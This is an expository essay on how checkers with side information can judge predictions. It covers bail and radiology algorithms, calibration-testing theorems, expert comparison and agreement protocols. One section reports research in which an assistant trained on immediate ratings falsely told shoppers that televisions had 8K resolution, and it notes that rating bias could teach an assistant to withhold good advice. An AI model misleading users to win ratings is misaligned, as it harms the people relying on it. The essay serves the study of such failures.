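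Radiologists also had information that CheXpert's predictions lacked, and it may not have come from the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the abnormality gets a higher score than one without it. CheXpert alone reached 0.85, and a formula that best combined CheXpert with a radiologist who had the history reached 0.88. The difference reflects both facts absent from the X-ray and things in the X-ray that CheXpert missed, and a better image model could eliminate the second part. CheXpert dates from 2019. For a newer system that could also read the notes, the history would be part of x rather than side information.

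### When the program's own input is wrong

Checkers can also know more than a program when its data is faulty. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such a failure in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a program gave staff a risk score from 1 to 20, based on hundreds of administrative records about the family. The county later discovered that some database queries had mistakenly returned zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

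Among reports with displayed scores from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low and about 30% of the others. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation, whatever the correct score was. Staff seem to have had good reason to treat them differently. In that range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

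Staff were less successful at spotting scores that were too high. They were noticeably less likely to investigate reports with these scores only when the displayed score was near the top of the scale. The program also marked the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, which staff could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those marked by mistake.

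The staff had heard the calls, which were not part of the program's input, but they could also look up the correct administrative records. The study cannot separate the effects of these two sources of information. Someone who spots a mistake by checking the correct records has side information relative to the broken program, but the program the county meant to use might have had the same records. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these staff had learned to make decisions before the program existed. New staff who had always worked with a score might not check the records as carefully.

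### Broken legs, real and imagined

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of useful side information in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Meehl nevertheless became one of the best-known defenders of formulas over expert judgment. In 1989, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that experts who are free to overrule a formula do so too often, and make more mistaken corrections than good ones.

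This can happen even to a checker with valuable knowledge. Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. In 20 cases, an exceptional circumstance, such as a broken leg, makes the program wrong. In the other 980, it is wrong 20% of the time, whatever the file contains. A checker spots all 20 exceptions, but she also sees 80 that aren't there, and she reverses the prediction in all 100 cases. She corrects the 20 real exceptions and, by luck, 16 of the others, but turns 64 correct predictions into errors. Total errors rise by 28. She would break even at about 33 imaginary exceptions.

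ExpertTest would still find that she has side information. When she overrules the program, it is wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% when she doesn't. Among pairs of cases with the same file, swaps that raise her error would outnumber swaps that lower it by more than two to one. A method for combining judgments could use her overrides to make a better predictor, but a manager who had to choose between her decisions and the program's should choose the program's. A positive result from ExpertTest is therefore not a reason to let an expert make the final decision.

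The evidence from American bail courts largely supports Meehl. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases in which 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city decided whether to release defendants before trial between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

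A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if both predict it equally well, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They used the nearly random assignment of judges to cases to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody could observe. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

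The judges had plenty of information that the algorithm did not use. They usually decided before the hearing, from a report that described the charges in detail and might mention that the defendant was homeless or that an official considered him a danger to a witness. To find out whether such facts helped, Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions using only the data the first algorithm used. The best judges made better decisions than the second algorithm predicted for them, so their other information was helping, but the rest made worse decisions than predicted, so for them the same kind of information was mostly noise.

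The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources. Both groups reported using the recorded data in much the same way.

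The bail algorithm was a simple points system, but more complex models available at the time predicted misconduct about equally well, so its simplicity probably doesn't explain the judges' results. Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and most of doctors' departures from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medication less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

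More recent evidence from hospitals is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied radiologists who worked with an AI system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the system, or they may have started checking less carefully. When they diagnosed a clot that the system had not reported, both the radiologist and the system found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologists were probably wrong to overrule the system in some of these cases. In others they may have been correct, since treatment can dissolve a clot within weeks.

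### Code that passes its tests

Programmers who review AI-written code, for example, appear to know more than the model does. Many benchmarks give an AI system a real problem from an open-source project and run automated tests on its solution. The project's maintainers can then judge the same code by their own standards.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 such problems. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 solutions written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each solution.

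The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68% of them. Their verdicts therefore depend partly on taste or chance, although they rated about 85% of the human solutions as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. METR corrected for this by dividing the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this correction, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

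The choice of checker can greatly change an estimate of what a model can do. One common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the experiment, METR estimated about 50 minutes if the automated tests decide success and about 8 minutes if the maintainers do. The models had one attempt at each problem, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying the maintainers, and notes that newer models might give different results.

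Most of the reasons for rejection don't depend on side information, although a maintainer knows a project far better than a visitor does. Some solutions failed to fix the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A reviewer could often find these faults from the code and documents that the model had, but the automated tests didn't check for them.

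METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with 18 tasks from two large projects that hold all their discussions in public. The researchers read every task description and concluded that none required private knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automated tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the automated tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems, but only one had a fault in its main functionality. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

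The automated tests were too small a class of distinguishers. The reviewers caught what the tests missed using the same x, so a developer could in principle close the gap by adding tests for documentation or style, but no additional test on x would have helped with the nurse's patients. Many real reviews will involve both problems. A maintainer may reject a change because it is untidy, or because the team agreed in conversation to replace that part of the program next month. The 2026 experiment did not separate such reasons, and some of a project's conventions may be known only to its maintainers.

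Missing context can also make a model look worse than it is. In a discussion of flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that the original problem descriptions were part of long exchanges between collaborators. Tests written after such an exchange may require details missing from the description, so a model that sees only the description can fail with a good solution. This seems to have been uncommon in the projects that METR studied. Its maintainers reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one of the problems, though METR had not picked the 31 at random.

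## Judging with later outcomes in hand

A checker's side information grows over time. Before an operation, a ward nurse knows which patients take blood thinners, which affects their risk of bleeding but does not determine whether they bleed. A week later she also knows who bled, so her side information z includes the outcome o itself, and she can distinguish reality from any forecast that is less than certain.

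### What time does to a test

Suppose the medical board waits until after the operation to show the nurse a file whose outcome is either real or simulated from the program's prediction of 0.3. She accepts the file if the outcome matches what she saw on the ward. Every real file passes, while a simulated one passes only if its outcome matches the real one, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Her advantage is therefore 0.42, compared with 0.267 when she had only the medication chart. Replacing q(x,z) with the outcome o in the earlier formula gives E|o − p|, which is also 0.42.

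A program that knew every patient's risk exactly would also fail. If it had the chart and predicted 0.7 for patients on blood thinners and 0.1 for the others, the nurse would have no advantage before the operation and an advantage of 0.26 afterwards.

The test also rewards false certainty. If the program predicted 0 for everyone, simulated outcomes would differ from real ones only for the 30% of patients who bled, so the nurse's advantage would be 0.3. By this measure, a program that rules out bleeding scores better than one that gives the correct rate. Squared error avoids this fault because it is lower for a prediction of 0.3 (0.21) than for a prediction of 0 (0.30). Statisticians call it a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the true chances.

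An auditor has to choose the test before the outcomes arrive in order to use them fairly. The nurse could write down in advance that the program understates the risk for the 100 patients on blood thinners. The program's predictions imply about 30 bleeds in that group, give or take four or five, and there are about 70. If she chose the group afterwards, she could pick only the patients who bled, and every prediction below 1 would be too low for them.

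Choosing a group after seeing the outcomes can mislead even if the group's definition doesn't mention them. Suppose every patient has a true bleeding risk of 30%, and an auditor sorts 5,000 of them into 100 groups of 50 by something irrelevant, such as date of birth. Each group should have about 15 bleeds, but the chance that at least one group will have 23 or more is roughly 70%. An auditor who reports only that group will seem to have found patients with a risk of at least 46%. For a single group named in advance, the chance of 23 or more bleeds is about 1.2%.

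A fair test also needs many cases. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, ask whether a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it then rained. Answering this takes a long record of forecasts. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits' ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time.

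### Passing without knowledge

Failing a calibration test by fifty percentage points is strong evidence against a forecaster, but passing one is much weaker evidence in her favour. If dry and wet days alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 0% before dry days and 100% before wet ones. A forecaster who says 10% before dry days and 90% before wet ones is not calibrated, although her forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%.

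In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. They measure miscalibration by the score

C = Σ (share of days with forecast p) × (rate of rain on those days − p)²

where the sum runs over all the forecasts p that the forecaster uses. Their theorem provides a way of choosing forecasts, partly at random, that almost certainly brings C close to zero in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster needs only the record of past forecasts and outcomes.

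The proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster, whose loss is her score C, and Nature, which stands for whatever produces the weather. Suppose first that Nature must announce its plan, including the probabilities of any random choices. The forecaster can then calculate the true chance of rain each day and forecast it, rounded to a fixed scale, which keeps C small. By the minimax theorem for games in which one side's loss is the other's gain, a player who may randomize can guarantee as good a result without hearing the opponent's random plan as she can after hearing it. Some randomized forecasting method therefore keeps C small for every possible sequence of weather.

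The randomness is essential because an adversary who knew a fixed forecasting rule could make it rain whenever the forecaster said less than 50% and keep it dry otherwise. At every forecast level she used, the frequency of rain would then differ from her forecast by at least 50 percentage points.

An auditor can apply a stricter test by checking selected days separately. If two dry days always follow two wet ones, a constant forecast of 50% is correct on average over all days, and also over odd days and over even days. But it fails on the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Foster and Vohra call a procedure that selects days in this way a checking rule. The rule must select each day before its outcome is known, which meets the requirement to fix groups in advance. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra later proved that a forecaster without knowledge can pass any countable collection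 of such rules, which may include every rule that a computer program could carry out. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and it concerns the past record. The forecaster's past forecasts can be consistent with the data even if her next one is useless.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to nearly any test that ends in a pass or a fail. The test must end after a finite number of days, and a forecaster who announces the true chances must pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those chances are. Somebody who knows nothing about the weather can also pass any such test with probability at least 1 − ε, on every possible sequence of outcomes, if they know the test. Keeping the test secret does not help much, because the forecaster can treat it as a random choice among known tests, and that mixture also meets both conditions. Olszewski's *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015)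 surveys this work under the name "strategic hypothesis testing".

Sandroni's theorem does not make outcome indistinguishability trivial. As Dwork and colleagues explain, a forecaster's goal is to pass a test as often as possible, while a predictor has to make a distinguisher accept simulated outcomes exactly as often as real ones. One distinguisher they describe compares the outcome rates of two groups and is more likely to accept when the rates are similar. If the real rates differ widely, it will often reject real data, so it is not a test that the truth always passes. The predictor's simulated outcomes must then be rejected equally often, which requires its developer to learn from real outcomes. Sandroni's forecaster only has to do as well as the process that does worst on the test.

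The theorems also assume that the auditor selects days using only facts that the forecaster has too. Suppose a barometer reads low on a random half of days and high on the rest, it rains after every low reading and never after a high one, and the forecaster cannot see the barometer. Her forecasts will be the same on average for wet and dry days. An auditor who checks the days after low and high readings separately will pass her only if her forecasts average 100% for the first group and 0% for the second, which she cannot achieve by randomizing. Side information recorded before the outcome therefore restores much of the power that tests based on outcomes lose under these theorems.

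### Tests that a single ignorant forecaster cannot pass

Changing the conditions of Sandroni's theorem can also make a test effective. One approach is to limit the forecaster's computing power, because passing a simple test may require far more computation than running it. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra in which the sequence of outcomes encodes a number followed by its possible factors. The test fails anyone who did not give a high probability to a correct list of factors when one appears. Checking a factorization is easy, but a forecaster who doesn't know the process would have to find the factors herself to pass, which is infeasible for large numbers as far as anyone knows.

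Another approach restricts which theories the forecaster may propose. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which the forecaster must name a date by which she will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. A forecaster who knows the process passes, and an uninformed one cannot manipulate the test. This works for processes that people can learn from data without having to keep learning forever, including the standard models in statistics.

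Stewart, an economist, relaxes the requirement that a true expert pass the test whatever the process is. Effective tests generally exist if the tester has prior beliefs about which processes are likely and accepts a small probability, under those beliefs, of failing a true expert, though this means she needs some knowledge of her own.

Auditors can also ask for a person's whole forecasting method, including what it would have predicted after events that never happened. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg designed a test that uses this information. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni later found a test of this type that rejects an ignorant forecaster after a finite time, though that time can be extremely long. If auditors may use only the forecasts made along the way, the impossibility result applies again. This resembles the earlier argument for giving auditors query access to risk scores.

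### Comparing two forecasters

Outcomes are much more informative when there is a rival forecaster to compare against. The board cannot tell from the bleeding program's squared error of 0.21 whether a better forecast was possible, because nobody knows the lowest error the process allows. This is why Foster and Vohra regard proper scoring rules as good for comparing forecasters but not for validating one alone. If the nurse writes down 0.7 or 0.1 for each patient before the operation and her squared error is 0.13, the board knows the program could have done better with her information.

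*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a test that multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred and favours the forecaster with the larger product. On the ward, the medication chart holds 0.19 nats of information, so the nurse's product grows relative to the program's by an average factor of e^0.19 per patient. After twenty typical patients, the outcomes are about 45 times as likely under her forecasts as under the program's.

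Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume that one of the two forecasters knows the true process. An ignorant rival is then unlikely to win unless her forecasts are close to the informed forecaster's in all but a fixed number of periods. That number does not depend on her strategy.

The impossibility theorem fails here because the informed forecaster knows which process generates the outcomes. Suppose a fair coin toss each morning sets the chance of rain to 90% or 10%. To anyone who hasn't seen the coin, rain is equally likely every day, so a constant forecast of 50% passes every test that the truth passes. The informed forecaster's only advantage is that she sees the coin, and this side information lets her forecast the correct 90% or 10% each day. If nine out of ten days go the way she expected, the outcomes are about 40 times as likely under her forecasts as under the constant forecast.

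*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses calibration instead. Its cross-calibration test groups periods by the combination of forecasts that everyone made. If one economist repeatedly puts the chance of rising unemployment at 40% when another puts it at 30%, the true frequency in those periods cannot match both forecasts, so at least one economist must fail if the disagreement recurs forever. On the ward, the test would split the patients to whom the program gave a 30% chance of bleeding into those to whom the nurse gave 70% and those to whom the nurse gave 10%. The bleeding rates in these two groups would be 70% and 10%, so the nurse would pass and the program would fail, although the program passes when tested alone.

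Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the process passes their test with probability 1, whatever the other forecasters do. When such a forecaster is present, each strategy an ignorant forecaster might use fails with probability 1 for all but a small set of possible processes. This set is small in a topological sense, which does not mean it is improbable. The time needed is finite but may have no uniform limit, unlike in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test.

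If nobody knows the process, a stricter version of cross-calibration still prevents two ignorant forecasters from both passing, except on a small set of outcome sequences. This requires that the forecasters not coordinate their random choices. The stricter test also sometimes fails a true expert, and one ignorant forecaster may still pass. If she knows her rival's method and the auditor's rule for comparing them, then together the method and the rule amount to an ordinary known test, and Sandroni's theorem applies again.

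Winning a comparison therefore doesn't make a forecaster right. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, give the example of two forecasters who say 60% and 10% every day when the true chance of rain is 50%. They propose ranking the first forecaster by

f / (f + g)

where f and g are the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the whole sequence of outcomes so far. After ten days, five of them rainy, the forecaster who says 60% has a rank of 0.99. She is closer to the truth than her rival but still wrong.

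Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that this ranking is essentially the only one that meets three conditions. It must ignore who the forecasters are. If one forecaster is right, the ranking must be unlikely to favour the other strongly. And if events occur that one forecaster thought much more likely than the other did, the ranking must leave her some chance of coming out ahead. They also prove that no test can always identify the correct forecaster. For example, if two forecasters differ only on the first day, no later outcome helps to decide between them.

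### Ratings before and after the consequences

Developers of AI assistants also have to decide when to ask for a judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they have to predict whether it will help.

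Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this gives an assistant an incentive to raise false hopes. They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Let U be the user's utility, which depends on the state of the world s, such as a television's real features, and on what the user does next. Then

foresight value = E[U], with s drawn from the user's beliefs after the conversation

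hindsight value = E[U], with s drawn from a world model that has not seen the conversation

A world model here is a system that predicts what will happen. The assistant can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes about the television, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the user does.

In one of their examples, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. Utility is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. A model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution. A shopper who believes this expects a utility of up to 1 but gets −1 after buying either of them. The honest answer, that none is suitable, leads to 0. The shopper would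 therefore rate the false claim above the honest answer immediately, but below it after delivery.

Until the television arrives, the shopper rating the assistant gets information largely from the assistant itself, which can therefore influence what the shopper knows. The nurse on the ward, by contrast, read the medication chart independently of the program, so the program could not change what she knew.

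A theorem in the same paper describes what happens if raters see more of the consequences. Suppose they observe N steps after the conversation, rewards at each step lie between r_min and r_max, and each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. The difference in value between two conversations, as measured over those N steps, is then within

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

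of the full difference. If raters choose the better conversation more reliably the larger the difference is, following a standard formula, their choices approach those of a rater who could see the whole future. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the possible error is 9 when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10, and less than 0.05 when N is 50.

The proof bounds only the value of the steps raters do not see. It relies on discounting, which gives little weight to harms that come late enough. It also assumes that raters observe the consequences correctly, so it does not show that simulated consequences are accurate.

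Waiting for real consequences can be slow, and exposing people to bad ones can be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played the shopper, chose a product, learned whether it met the requirement and then rated the conversation. When they trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate ratings with one common algorithm, its normalized rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the shoppers' true utility was −0.71. When they trained it on ratings made with simulated hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the utility was 0.18.

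Two hundred people then tested two assistants, both based on Llama-3-8B, in ten shopping scenarios. Half used the assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half used the one trained with simulated hindsight. Participants asked about hidden product features, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product. The regret rate is how often buyers returned it.

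| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two assistants' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, which is well within chance variation for groups of 100 people. Once the buyers knew what they had bought, their ratings of the two assistants differed by more than a full point. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility, so even a careful analysis of them would not have identified the shoppers it had misled.

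Participants received real facts about the products, but their purchases were hypothetical and the study took about five minutes. Someone who has lived with a bad purchase for a year may judge it differently. The human results also cover only shopping, but in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice, training on immediate ratings likewise raised satisfaction while lowering true utility.

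A world model simulated the outcomes used in training. Simulated outcomes depend only on chance and what the model was given, so they add no further information about the real outcome. They help because ratings then rest on predictions that the assistant can't influence, instead of beliefs that it can. Liang and colleagues found that hindsight still helped when the assistant's own small model simulated the outcomes, though true utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18. But if a world model wrongly represents a certain television as excellent, simulated buyers will be satisfied with it, and an assistant can earn high ratings by recommending it. Detecting the mistake would require evidence from real televisions.

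### Outcomes that nobody sees

Liang and colleagues also report a failure. A shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the options had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The shopper bought it and learned that it met the requirement, but not that the cheaper one did too. The true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, and the shopper had no evidence that it could have been 1, because buyers see the results only of the option they choose.

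Missing outcomes can mislead an auditor even more when someone's side information determines which outcomes are missing. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017. Bail is a standard example, because a court learns whether defendants commit new offences only if it releases them.

Suppose the ward's surgeons know which patients take blood thinners and postpone their operations. The board then sees outcomes for only 200 of the 300 patients, and about 20 of them bleed. That 10% rate makes the program's prediction of 0.3 look three times too high, though 0.3 is exactly right for all 300 patients. If the developer retrains the program on these outcomes, it will predict 0.1 for everyone. If a new surgeon trusts that number and operates on everyone, 30% of them will bleed.

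More data of the same kind would not correct this. With 20 observed bleeds, the overall rate could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 100 patients would have bled, to 40%, if all of them would have. The sample is unrepresentative because the surgeons knew z when they chose patients. If they had used only the file, the observed patients with a given x would be typical of everyone with that x. The bail study described earlier could estimate the missing outcomes because courts assigned cases to strict and lenient judges almost at random. A hospital could get similar evidence if the decision to postpone varied for reasons unrelated to the patients' risk, such as which surgeon was on duty.

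### Outcomes that the prediction changed

Even a complete record of outcomes can be misleading if people acted on the predictions. Suppose a program correctly predicts a 0.7 risk of bleeding for each of 100 surgical patients on blood thinners. Doctors respond by stopping the drug well before the operation, which lowers the risk to 0.1, and only about 10 patients bleed. The program appears to have overstated the risk by sixty percentage points, although doctors prevented most of the bleeds by acting on its prediction.

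In some cases no prediction can match the outcome it produces. If the doctors stop the drug whenever the predicted risk is at least 0.5, the bleeding rate is 10% after a high prediction and 70% after a low one. Foster and Vohra's random forecasts do not solve this problem. Their theorem allows the weather to depend on earlier forecasts but not on the current one, whereas the doctors read the current prediction before they act.

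A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If admission leads to more procedures, as it may have in the emergency departments described earlier, a worthless score that doctors use to decide whom to admit will seem to predict procedures. An auditor who relies on the outcome would approve that score and reject the valuable one in the blood thinner case.

A prediction is more useful if it is made separately for each action, such as 0.7 if the patient continues the drug and 0.1 if the patient stops. The auditor can then compare each number with the outcomes of patients who took that action. But each patient either continues or stops, so the outcome of the other action is missing. The comparison is fair only if doctors did not use side information about the patients' risk to choose who continued.

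### Good decisions with bad results

Later outcomes can distort a checker's view of a decision that was sensible at the time. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported in 1988 that people rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly, even if they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

Chance alone makes a single outcome a poor guide to the quality of a decision. Suppose two surgeons choose operations with equal benefits for similar patients, but one operation has a 10% risk of a bleed and the other has a 20% risk. The safer choice has the better result in 18% of such pairs, the worse result in 8%, and the same result in 74%. Over many pairs, the surgeon who makes the safer choice will have fewer patients who bleed, so a large sample reduces the effect of bad luck.

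A large sample does not remove outcome bias, because the error is in how the checker judges each case. Suppose a manager reprimands surgeons after every bleed, however low the risk was, but never for refusing to operate. Surgeons can avoid reprimands by refusing even the patients who would benefit most. An AI assistant trained on ratings with the same bias could learn to withhold good advice that occasionally turns out badly.

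An outcome can help in judging a decision when it is evidence about something the checker did not know. Suppose a manager thinks a surgeon is equally likely to take a 10% or a 70% risk of a bleed. If a bleed occurs, the probability that the surgeon took the higher risk rises from 50% to 87.5%. If the manager already knows that the risk was 10% and that the surgeon had no better option, the bleed is not further evidence against the decision. To tell these situations apart later, a hospital needs a record, written before the operation, of what the surgeon knew and what risk she expected.

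## Checkers who consult one another

A program can pass every test that two checkers can run separately and still fail when they combine what they know. Suppose half of patients and half of donors have blood type A, and the rest have type B. A patient who receives the other type always has a reaction. Somebody has mixed up the labels, so each patient gets a bag at random. A program with no information about either type gives every patient a ½ probability of a reaction. A nurse knows the patient's type, and a laboratory technician knows the type in the bag.

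The nurse and the technician each hold one random bit, and the outcome is 1 exactly when the bits differ. From the patient's type alone, the nurse can predict only that half of such patients will react, so q equals p and her advantage is 0. The same is true of the technician. Together they know the outcome for certain, so q is always 0 or 1 and their advantage, E|q − p|, is ½. They accept a file if its outcome fits the two types, so they accept every real file and reject half of the simulated ones. Each bit alone gives 0 nats of information about the outcome, while both together give 0.69 nats, the outcome's full entropy.

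The two don't have to speak to each other. The nurse can write down which type the bag must have held if the outcome on the file is real, and the technician can write down which type it did hold. Either list alone looks like a series of coin tosses. But an auditor who compares them will find that the entries always match for real files and match only half the time for simulated ones.

### Security against coalitions

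In secret sharing, cryptographers deliberately split a secret among several people so that small groups learn nothing about it but larger groups can recover it. In a simple version of Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme, the secret s is a number from 0 to 10. A dealer picks another number r in that range at random and gives person i a share equal to the remainder when s + r × i is divided by 11. Someone with one share cannot rule out any secret, because exactly one r fits each s. Two people together have two points on a line, so they can solve for s. With t random numbers instead of one, any t people learn nothing, but any t + 1 can recover the secret.

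The security claim therefore always includes a maximum group size. A similar guarantee for checkers would say that, for every group S of at most t people who pool their side information z_S,

E|q(x, z_S) − p(x)| ≤ ε

More information never lowers a group's largest advantage, so an auditor could check only the groups of exactly t people. But even 20 checkers form 190 pairs and 15,504 groups of five, and the auditor would need records of what every member of a group knew about the same patients. Passing the check for groups of one size also doesn't guarantee passing it for groups with one more person. If six people each hold a random bit and the outcome is 1 when the bits add up to an odd number, any five of them have an advantage of 0, but all six together have an advantage of ½.

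A dealer can prove that a scheme is secure because the dealer chooses the shares. Hospitals don't choose what their staff find out, so a designer would need some assumption about how the facts fit together. One possibility is that the checkers' facts are independent of each other given the file and the outcome, as when two people see separate, unreliable signs of the same bleed. In that case

I(O; Z₁, Z₂ | X) ≤ I(O; Z₁ | X) + I(O; Z₂ | X)

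and limits on individual checkers simply add up. If ten people hold at most 0.0002 nats each, the group holds at most 0.002, and the earlier bound limits its advantage against p* to about 0.03, compared with 0.01 for one person. The blood types violate this assumption completely, because once a reaction has occurred, the patient's type determines the bag's.

### Agreeing by exchanging estimates

People who confer often tell each other what they expect without listing everything they know. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two honest people who reason perfectly and started with the same probabilities for everything, but have since learned different things. If their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then the estimates must be equal. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described how two such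 people can reach agreement through conversation. The two take turns announcing their current estimates, and each updates on what the other has just said. If the number of possible situations is finite, they eventually agree.

For example, suppose a surgeon on the ward knows which patients have had a serious bleed before. Half of the patients in each medication group have, and the risks are as follows:

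| | Earlier bleed | No earlier bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| No blood thinners | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The nurse, who knows only the medication, still says 0.7 or 0.1. The surgeon, who knows only the history, says 0.4 or 0.2. For a patient with both risk factors, the nurse begins with 0.7. The surgeon infers from this that the patient is on blood thinners and answers 0.9. The nurse then accepts 0.9, which is higher than either would have said alone.

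Aaronson (2005) points out in *The Complexity of Agreement* that this is very unlike an ordinary argument. If Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 and Bob has just said 5%, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to move, on average, to 90% after he hears hers. The nurse is in the same position. She doesn't know the patient's history, so she expects the surgeon to answer 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, which averages 0.7.

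Aaronson found that two people can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after exchanging about 1/(δε²) messages, however much they know. Two-bit messages are enough. The result went against his earlier suspicion that honest people disagree because reaching agreement would take too long.

Tracking the mean squared error is one way to see why. When the surgeon replies, he knows the nurse's estimate and has other information too, so his error is lower than hers by exactly the average squared gap between their estimates. On the ward, the error falls from 0.13 to 0.115. If the estimates differ by at least ε in a share δ of cases, the error falls by at least δε². The error starts at no more than ¼, so the estimates can differ this much at most 1/(4δε²) times, or 250 times if ε and δ are both 0.1.

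For larger groups, Aaronson's bound also depends on the number of people and on how many steps a message takes to get from one person to another. He gave a procedure for people with limited computing power. A referee with unlimited computing power must be unable to tell people following the procedure from perfect reasoners, a standard that resembles outcome indistinguishability. The computing time doesn't depend on how much the people know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and Aaronson calls the procedure impractical.

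All of this assumes that people start with the same probabilities. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops that assumption by having the participants first talk until they share a starting point. In the worst case, the number of messages this takes grows with the number of possible situations, whereas Aaronson's bound does not depend on that number.

### Agreeing without learning anything

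If the nurse and the technician follow the same procedure, they both say ½ and stop there. They agree, but their squared error is 0.25, and combining what they know would bring it to zero. Neither learns anything from hearing "½", because the other would have said it in any case. Stating the blood type would take no longer and would give them the answer.

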